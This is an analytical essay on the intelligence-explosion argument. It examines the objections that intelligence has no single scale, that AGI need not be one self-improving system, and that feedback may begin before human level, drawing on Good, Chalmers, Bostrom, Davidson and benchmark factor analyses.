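# Three objections to the intelligence-explosion argument: one scale of intelligence, one system, and takeoff only after human level

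## The intelligence-explosion argument and the three assumptions critics find in it

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI improving AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have since reworked the idea, and forecasts of how suddenly AI might transform the world still depend on it.

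Critics say the argument relies on three assumptions. The single-quantity assumption is that one scale can measure intelligence and rank all minds. The single-system assumption is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives as one program or agent that improves itself. The human-level-threshold assumption is that AI adds nothing important to AI progress until it matches people. How much the objections weaken the argument depends on whether it needs these assumptions, and not all of its best-known proponents made them.

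AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether one system does them all or many systems divide them up. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both definitions follow Tom Davidson, who modelled the transition in detail in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large economic effect to matching and then far surpassing people. Writers disagree about when it starts, so they often talk past one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson mostly measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. A decade of upheaval could therefore pass after takeoff starts by Davidson's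 definition and before it starts by Bostrom's. In the first part of the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson also distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects on the world grow, since regulation or a shortage of equipment can hold back the effects while the abilities improve rapidly.

### Four versions of the argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) treats that sentence as the canonical statement of the hypothesis.

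By definition, a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But it doesn't follow that the improvements will stay large enough to be useful. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good overlooks this possibility when he writes "unquestionably", and most of the later literature is about how likely it is.

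David Chalmers, a philosopher, laid out the steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote AI for machines of human level or above, AI+ for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His premises are these:

1. People will build AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
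3. AI++ will then follow soon after AI+, again unless something prevents it.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long if nothing gets in the way. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. He calls anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones a defeater. Examples are a war, a ban, or lack of interest. The third premise contains Good's feedback loop, and Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. That thesis would be false in a world that followed my diminishing series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%.

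Bostrom turned the question into a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the total skilled design effort that people outside the system and the system itself put into improving it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so high recalcitrance means little improvement per unit of work. Crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system starts to contribute more of the effort than people do. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the order of events in his diagram: machine intelligence passes human level, reaches crossover, matches the whole of human civilisation, and ends at what he calls strong superintelligence.

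After crossover, if effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, intelligence increases by a fixed amount each year, so there is no intelligence explosion. If recalcitrance falls instead, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom thought low recalcitrance was plausible enough to take seriously the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which a system goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days.

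In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much more cognitive work results from using cognitive work to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. He looked for clues in the evolution of human brains and in the gains from extra speed and size, and argued that the returns are probably high, but he did not put a number on the resulting speed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that accompanied his report, Davidson points out that the 2013 paper does not argue for a takeoff of weeks over one of years, although Yudkowsky had written in 2008 of reaching superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". Davidson offers his own model as one way to answer Yudkowsky's question with numbers.

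### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The simplest way to get a number is to leave intelligence out and count software efficiency. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI a given stock of chips can train and run compared with some starting year. Let I be cumulative research input, all the work that has ever gone into improving the software. Suppose the two are related, in suitable units, by

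S = I^r

Doubling cumulative research input, I, then multiplies software efficiency, S, by 2^r, so r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. At r = 2, doubling research doubles efficiency twice, while at r = 0.5, research must quadruple to double efficiency once. Software efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as cumulative research. Davidson's 2023 figure for r was about 1.25, so his forecast of 25% yearly growth in cumulative spending gave 31% yearly growth in software efficiency, a doubling about every 2.2 years.

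As long as people do the research, better software does not produce more researchers, because their number depends on budgets and on how many people train for the job. If AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, however, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles yearly research input. Yearly input is then proportional to S, and therefore to I^r.

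Now compare one doubling of S with the next. For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The second doubling starts from an I that is already larger by that factor, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the first one did. But the AI workforce is twice as large throughout. Divide the extra work by the extra workers:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

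The outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1. The table shows ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, assuming the first takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | about 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years |

At r = 1.5 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. This can't happen in practice, because the software would run into physical limits or r would fall as the easy improvements ran out. The formula gives the condition for acceleration, but it can't be used to predict where the acceleration ends.

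This is Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance, with software efficiency (S) in place of intelligence. Optimisation power is proportional to S, and recalcitrance is proportional to S^(1/r − 1). As the software improves, recalcitrance rises if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is above 1.

But an r below 1 does not guarantee a slow transition. The length of the first doubling is an input to the table, and full automation could greatly shorten it by suddenly enlarging the research workforce. Davidson wrote in 2023 that software was already doubling about once a year from human effort alone, and that the first doubling after AGI would probably take a month or less. If the r = 0.8 row starts from one month instead of one year, the ten doublings take about 25 months. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, but the ten together are still several times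 faster than ten yearly doublings. Whether that counts as an explosion is partly subjective.

The formula describes full automation only. If people still do some of the research, yearly input no longer rises in step with S, because a slow task that AI cannot yet do can become a bottleneck for the whole process. The derivation also assumes that AI researchers can multiply without running short of chips for their experiments, and it leaves out experiments that take a long time. Luuk simulated an agent that improves itself by testing hypotheses. Greater intelligence helps the agent choose the right hypothesis but does not shorten the test. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in about 9 time units when each test took 1, and in about 900 when each test took 100. He grants that purely digital work, which includes much of software research, avoids the worst of these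 delays.

### The three objections

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, objected to the idea that intelligence has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". A calculator, a chess program and a novelist are good at different things, and without a common scale it is unclear what "twice as intelligent" means or what is supposed to be growing exponentially. On his website, The Technium, Kevin Kelly later made the same objection to the graph in Bostrom's book.

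The economist Robin Hanson argued against a single self-improving system in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book. Hanson expected progress to come from many projects that trade and copy one another's advances, so that no single system would pull far ahead of the rest by improving itself. The AI researcher François Chollet has since objected to locating intelligence in individual agents at all.

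Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds AI that is extremely good at improving AI, people will already be using AI that is slightly worse at it. The feedback would then start weakly, before AI reaches human level. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives an example: a code-writing model such as Codex speeds up research a little, a system that helps predict good parameter values perhaps speeds it up more, and near-human autonomous systems could do most of the work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists minor cases that have already happened, including two in which AI that did not match people in general found better algorithms for training neural networks (2016) and a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022).

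These critics disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sorts the main participants by their public views, and lists Christiano as expecting an explosion without a sudden jump around human level. Hanson expects no explosion. So a critic can object to the argument's picture of an intelligence explosion and still expect one.

The objections also relate to the algebra in different ways. S is a single number that measures software efficiency. The single-quantity objection applies to the next step, where more efficient software is assumed to yield more of every kind of research labour. The one-system objection concerns the number of systems, which does not appear in the formula. A thousand AI researchers will do as well as one, provided they can build on each other's improvements. The threshold objection concerns the years before full automation,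 which the formula does not cover.

### What the classic texts assume

None of the four authors holds all three assumptions in the plain form that critics attack.

| Text | One scale of intelligence? | One self-improving system? | No contribution before human level? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good 1965 | Partly: compares people and machines activity by activity, then speaks of intelligence as a whole | Partly: one machine starts the process, but it designs successors | Starts the explosion above human level; does not rule out earlier help |
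| Chalmers 2010 | In the main argument; a second version does without it | No: a series of systems, each building the next | Starts from human-level AI; does not rule out earlier help |
| Bostrom 2014 | In the equation and graph; less so in his account of the forms of superintelligence | Often, but he allows for collective superintelligence | Starts the takeoff clock at human level; lets the system's share of the work grow towards crossover |
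| Yudkowsky 2013 | Largely, as a working simplification | Favours a local explosion but argues for it | No: treats the minimum ability needed as an open question |

Good's definition doesn't require a common scale of intelligence, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity outranks them however we weight the activities. He introduces a scale later, when he says the intelligence of man would be left far behind, and readers rely on one when they ask how far behind.

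Chalmers anticipated the single-quantity objection in a section of his paper on an explosion "without intelligence". The argument there needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems that have it. If other abilities that people care about go along with that capacity, they rise too. This is a good reply to the claim that the argument fails without a general scale of intelligence, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether skill at AI research is such a capacity and how far other abilities rise with it.

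Bostrom is the hardest to place, and critics aim at him most often. His equation has one quantity on the left-hand side, but MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes, such as the claim that intelligence can be infinite. Bostrom also describes collective superintelligence, a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance far outstrips that of any existing cognitive system, which need not be a single program. The crossover also counts against the simple reading of the threshold assumption. If effort from inside and outside the system adds up, the system's contribution can grow from small to dominant without a sudden change at human level. Still, one of his routes to a fast takeoff does include a threshold. A subsystem improves rapidly but adds to overall performance only once it passes a certain level,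 and overall performance then jumps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that this presupposes the very rapid progress it is meant to explain. That seems right about the speed, though the case does show how a gradual improvement in one part could look sudden from outside.

Yudkowsky came closest to the single-system picture, and he knew that it needed defending. The 2013 paper discusses separately whether an explosion would be local or distributed and what minimum ability would set one off. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that it matters little whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single agency, so long as the whole behaves "in a coherent goal-directed way as seen from outside". A hundred copies of one model working for one company might meet that condition, but Hanson's many rival projects would not. Yudkowsky and Hanson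 disagree largely about which of these the future will resemble.

The three objections arose separately. Hanson was arguing about the economics of innovation six years before Bostrom's book appeared, Davis was reviewing that book, and Christiano was disputing how abruptly AI would overtake people. Davidson's 2023 work touches on all three, in scattered places and mostly through modelling choices. He allows AGI to be many narrow systems working together and thinks his model fits that reading better. He measures takeoff from a point well below human level. He also criticizes some of the evidence for a fast takeoff, such as the comparison of human and chimpanzee brains, for placing intelligence on a one-dimensional spectrum when AI is likely to be far better at some tasks than at others.

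## Philosophical arguments: can intelligence be ranked on one scale?

Critics who make the single-quantity objection think that no suitable quantity exists for the vertical axis of a graph of intelligence against time. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*, gives the example of ranking a gorilla, a parrot, an octopus and a squirrel by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for a correct order, because zoologists measure many kinds of cognition in many ways and have no common measure. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond what any person can do, although people are better at most other things.

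Kelly compares the mistake of ranking intelligence on one scale to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with people at the top. Every living species has about three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so biologists can draw them all on the rim of one circle, with bacteria as highly evolved as we are. He expects AI to branch similarly into many kinds of mind, each better than people at something, and he calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept".

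That conclusion is too strong. The squirrel example shows only that some pairs of minds can't be ranked. A machine that beat people at every task would be smarter than people in a clear sense. Kelly also doubts that anyone will build such a machine, because engineers always face tradeoffs and so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical thing that person does. This is true, but the industrial revolution happened anyway, because many specialised machines together were enough.

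### Total and partial orders

In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Vincent Müller puts the objection in mathematical terms, remarking that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "seem to assume" that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents form a total order. This is a comment on two authors, and it is more cautious than claiming that the argument can't work without a total order. The current edition, from 2026, omits the remark.

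In a total order, any two things can be compared. People's heights form one, if we allow ties. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. Suppose one system outranks another only if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. System A scores 9 out of 10 at mathematics and 4 at writing, while System B scores 5 and 8, so neither outranks the other. System C scores 10 and 9, so it outranks both. A partial order can therefore put one system above the rest. The usual definition of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, mostly relies on comparisons like C's with A and B. But "nearly" allows some exceptions, and someone has to judge whether they matter.

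A weighted average easily turns a partial order into a total one. If mathematics has weight w and writing has weight 1 − w, A scores 4 + 5w and B scores 8 − 3w. A ranks higher when w is above one half, and B when it is below. Each choice of w gives a different single-number measure of intelligence, so there are infinitely many. The philosophical dispute is about whether we have a good reason to prefer one of them.

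Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we have no single scale for ranking intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a vast number of both, and any way of listing and weighting them is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model would give it a very different score. Our choice of tasks also tends to favor humans. We learn languages easily, but our working memory is tiny and most of our plans would fail at once in the deep sea. It is also unclear whether seeing should count as intelligence. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles.

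IQ tests do not solve the problem. Language models already score above the human average on them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes the models human-level AGI. Perhaps a person's score predicts other abilities because those abilities are correlated in people, which need not be true in a machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. For example, an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think this mistake only reveals a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people, whereas it would put the classifier far below us if intelligence were a single quantity. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, therefore warns that anyone who expects AI to become like us before it surpasses us might be caught off guard.

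I think their argument succeeds for pairs like A and B but is much weaker where every reasonable weighting gives the same ranking. They partly acknowledge this by accepting that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They also say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, but someone who asks how quickly AI could improve AI has already specified a goal.

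### Legg and Hutter's single number

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter made a serious attempt to find weights that don't depend on taste. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they proposed this measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is an agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. Each environment μ responds to actions with observations and rewards, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all these environments, where each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

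The measure gives every agent one number, so it puts all agents in a total order. Nobody can calculate the number exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment, but the definition is precise. The weights follow a version of Occam's razor that favours simple environments.

The ranking depends on these weights. For example, if there are two environments whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the other, while Agent B earns 0.6 and 0.2. A's total is about 0.078 and B's is about 0.081, so B ranks slightly higher. But the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language that reverses the two lengths, A scores 0.125 and B about 0.044, so by this measure A is now almost three times as intelligent as B, although neither agent has changed.

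For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. Here, though, the weight depends exponentially on program length, so a translator of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Hutter and Jan Leike later studied the problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

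Even if everyone agreed on the programming language, Υ would be a poor guide to who is good at AI research. A data centre full of half-finished experiments takes a very long program to describe, so the formula gives it almost no weight.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

If every problem is given equal weight, no method ranks above another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search methods in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They showed that any two methods that never try the same option twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems on a finite set of options. Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples the year before.

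A small example shows why. There are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. One learner sees the first two digits and guesses that the third will repeat the second, which is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. Another always guesses that the digit will change, which is right for the other four. Any other rule, however clever, would also be right for half the sequences, because for each one it predicts correctly there is another with the same first two digits that it gets wrong.

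The theorems don't prove Kelly's claim that a mind "can only have tradeoffs", because they average over all possible problems, and nearly all of those have no pattern to find. Fewer than one in a thousand binary sequences of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Our world is far more regular. If digits repeat 90% of the time, the first learner is right 90% of the time and the second only 10%.

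So the theorems don't rule out one system being better than another at practically everything people care about, but they also don't show that all systems can be ranked in a single order. Even in a regular world, one system could be better at mathematics and another at writing.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Even if all systems could be ranked by intelligence, the ranking would not determine the shape of the growth curve. If four generations of AI score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on an intelligence test, their scores grow exponentially. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each score and adding 1 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which keeps the order but makes the growth linear. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one. He restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions about what would be far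 beyond human intelligence.

The same issue came up when Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress in AI. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so AI climbs the levels at a steady rate. Kelly considers this almost the opposite of an explosion. Whether he is right depends on how much more AI can do at each level. If each level doubles the rate at which AI makes discoveries, a steady climb means exponential growth in discoveries.

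A well-known picture of takeoff relies on distances of this kind. In 2008, Yudkowsky drew a line from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a village idiot and Einstein, and Bostrom later used a similar drawing in *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky's line puts the idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, though we tend to think of them as opposite extremes, and leaves plenty of room above them. An AI that moved along the line at constant speed would seem stupid for a long time, then pass the whole human range almost at once.

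The idiot and Einstein do belong close together if the line measures how similar two brains are, but on a line that measures contributions to physics, the idiot belongs next to the mouse. Chalmers similarly notes that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. So we can't tell from the picture how long AI will spend within the human range. AI also passes through that range at different times for different skills, as it did for arithmetic and chess.

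AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that intelligence has many sides but calls the objection a quibble. The blog post draws on a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could be larger than a person because height, weight and volume are different measures. The parody is effective because a cargo ship is larger than a person on all three. But these measures tend to increase together for simple physical reasons, and the dispute is about whether mental skills in AI do too.

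The post suggests treating AGI as the point when we can no longer find any way that AI is less capable than people. This avoids choosing weights, but it could set the date very late, since AI might transform research long before its last weakness disappears. The date might never come if one commenter is right that even very skilled AI will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb.

### Replies that do without a common scale

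Yudkowsky now agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, answer "No" in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they say their case doesn't need it to be one. They argue that animal intelligence has no single scale either, yet there is an obvious gap between people and chimpanzees, and only people have been to the moon. In their view, AI could also have weaknesses and still far surpass us.

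The chimpanzee example shows that one kind of mind can gain an overwhelming advantage without being better at everything. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because evolution took millions of years to produce the gap and chimpanzees had no part in designing people. Yudkowsky and Soares would need other evidence that AI will improve AI, or that it will do so quickly.

Chalmers goes further in the second version of his argument, replacing intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity. Let G be a system's level of some capacity, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest G it could give to a system it builds. He calls G self-amplifying if we can build something with more G than we have and any increase in G from then on brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.

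Suppose people have G = 1 and can build a system with G = 1.2. The new system has 1.2 times our G, so it can build a successor with at least 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. By the 26th generation, G has passed 100. Now let H be some other capacity we care about, perhaps a particular kind of reasoning. H can follow G loosely, as long as a big enough increase in G produces any given level of H. If H rises 100-fold only when G rises 1,000-fold, that rise in H takes 38 generations instead of 26.

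Research presumably takes more than one skill. Chalmers allows for this, since two capacities can amplify each other if high levels of both lead to much higher levels of both. The correlations need to hold only within some type of system that we can build and that can go on building others of its type, not for every possible mind.

None of this establishes that any real capacity is self-amplifying. Whether increases are "proportionate" depends on the units, as the shape of the curve did, and returns may diminish whichever capacity we choose. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on undersupported assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. A critic can therefore accept the rebuilt argument's treatment of scales and still reject the argument because its assumptions about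 growth lack support.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also sets general intelligence aside, but to argue against an explosion. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance in virtually all domains of interest. Benthall points out that only the domains that help to raise intelligence matter for an explosion, and that researchers can study these one at a time. He chooses prediction because many other tasks depend on it.

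A system could improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. Benthall argues that a system has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data, and data has to come from the outside world. He concludes that a system can't easily get much better at prediction by rewriting its own algorithms, though he admits this is not a decisive argument against an explosion.

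The limits on accuracy and speed would matter if AI were already close to them, but he gives no reason to think it is. AI might improve a thousandfold before reaching them. His point about data is stronger, because AI researchers find out which designs work largely by running experiments, and a cleverer researcher would still have to run some of them. His narrower question is a better one to argue about than whether "intelligence" will explode.

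### Comparing systems by their research output

We can compare two systems by what they produce even when we can't rank them by ability. Suppose two systems are looking for better training algorithms, and each runs one experiment at a time. System A writes the code for an experiment in 2 hours, but only 5% of its ideas work. System B takes 18 hours, but 15% of its ideas work. A is the better programmer and B is the better judge of ideas, so neither outranks the other.

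| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to write the code | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| Share of ideas that work | 5% | 15% |
| Improvements in 100 days if each experiment runs for 6 hours | 15 | 15 |
| Improvements in 100 days if each experiment runs for 30 hours | 3.75 | 7.5 |

If each experiment takes 6 hours, A completes 300 in 100 days and B completes 100, and each finds an average of 15 improvements. If each improvement makes the software 1% more efficient, both systems raise its efficiency by about 16%. The way the project works determines how much programming and judgement each contribute, so we didn't have to decide which is the more important part of intelligence.

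If the experiments take 30 hours, writing code quickly helps much less, and B finds twice as many improvements as A. So even this comparison depends on the length of the experiments, the number of chips and the kind of project. But for any particular project there is a fact about which system gets more done, and we could learn it from records of the work.

The single-quantity objection refutes the idea that all of AI's abilities rise together on one curve. A modeller can still use one number as a simplification, as in the one-dimensional variant of Davidson's takeoff model, but that number doesn't measure everything a mind can do. The objection doesn't rule out the feedback loop, because the output of AI systems that do research can accelerate even though nobody can put a single number on their intelligence.

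However, extra copies share the same weaknesses. A thousand copies of System A are no better at judging ideas than one copy. If progress came to depend on something A couldn't do at all, more copies would not help, and people would have to do that part themselves.

The objection to a single scale of intelligence matters most for abilities outside AI research. Chalmers says that programming ability could explode without much improvement in solving scientific or social problems. He suspects that enough abilities will rise together to make an explosion interesting, but calls the extent of the correlation an open question. Factor analyses of AI test scores can help answer part of that question.

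He also suggests an indirect route. A system that is good at design but bad at, say, medicine might build another system that is good at medicine. This seems plausible where a computer can generate the training data and check the answers. It is harder where the data comes from slow experiments. Kelly makes this point when he criticises "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and many experiments on living cells take months or years however well they are designed. An intelligence explosion confined to software could therefore leave AI vastly better at AI research while its medical knowledge improved much more slowly.

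## Statistical studies: do AI test scores reduce to one factor?

Chalmers left open how strongly the abilities of AI systems are correlated. There are now enough test scores to start answering that question. Developers and outside evaluators run AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, one number may summarise most of the scores.

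### How the methods work

Suppose five models take three tests. The last two columns come from a principal component analysis of the scores.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Writing | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 30 | 40 | 40 | −1.6 | 0 |
| W | 40 | 30 | 30 | −2.0 | 0 |
| X | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Y | 60 | 50 | 70 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Z | 70 | 70 | 60 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

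The analysis first standardises each test by subtracting the test's average from every score and dividing the result by the test's standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the total variance of the three tests is 3. Maths correlates at 0.8 with both coding and writing, and coding correlates with writing at 0.7.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here it is 0.59 × maths + 0.57 × coding + 0.57 × writing. Its variance, 2.53, is 84% of the total. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. It is proportional to coding minus writing and accounts for 10% of the variance, and the third accounts for the remaining 6%.

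A large first component mostly means that the tests correlate. If every pair of K tests had the same correlation c, the first component's share of the variance would be (1 + (K − 1)c) ÷ K. A system that scores higher on this component can still be worse at some tasks. For example, Z is well ahead of Y on the first component, but Y is the better writer.

The simplest version of factor analysis assumes that each standardised score is a hidden factor multiplied by a loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. Loadings of 0.96 for maths and 0.84 for the other two tests reproduce all three correlations, since 0.96 × 0.84 is about 0.8 and 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. The squared loadings add up to 2.31, so the factor explains 77% of the total variance. It also explains 100% of the common variance, the part that the tests share, because it is the only factor. The same table of scores can therefore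 give 84%, 77% or 100%, so published figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

Most of the studies below use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in random data with the same number of rows and columns.

### From three factors to one

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The single component that best summarizes people's scores typically explains 40–60% of the variance, as David Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Most modern IQ tests follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists still disagree about whether a single capacity causes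 the correlations. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that they could arise because different tests draw on many of the same small mental processes.

Early studies of language models reached different answers. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for the largest share of the common variance, 33%, and had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning, according to Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

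David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed scores from far more models (591) on twelve tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), they found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the total variance. One factor alone did not fit their data well, so they added a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) related a few principal components of test scores to training compute and used them to predict how models would perform on further tasks.

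The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. A factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover, and psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people. The number of factors found also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that kept eight factors under a looser rule than parallel analysis.

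Later studies using parallel analysis have mostly found one dominant factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one even in eight Danish-language tests, where the first component explained 75% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found the same percentage for ten common benchmarks using factor analysis. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the leading models through one set of tests under the same conditions.

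| Study | Models | Tests | Share of total variance | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% | Factor analysis |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | Factor analysis |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at several effort settings) | 12 | 79.4% | Principal components |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Principal components |

### The effect of release dates

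All four percentages are higher than the usual human figure, but that doesn't mean AI has a stronger general factor than people do. If psychologists gave reading, arithmetic and running tests to children aged 5 to 15, the older children would do better at all three, so the first component would be very large and would mostly measure age.

Release date plays a similar role for AI. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model's score was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. He also analysed separate periods using four benchmarks. The share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for four models released after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. He takes this drop as a sign that models are starting to specialise, but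 four models are far too few to establish that, and he calls the results provisional.

Zhu made a similar correction with factor analysis. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of release date cut the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true drop could be zero or very large. The correction also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because developers have found better methods. It is most useful for testing whether models released at about the same time differ along one dimension. They mostly do, though the pattern is less clear than in the raw scores.

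### Epoch's single scale

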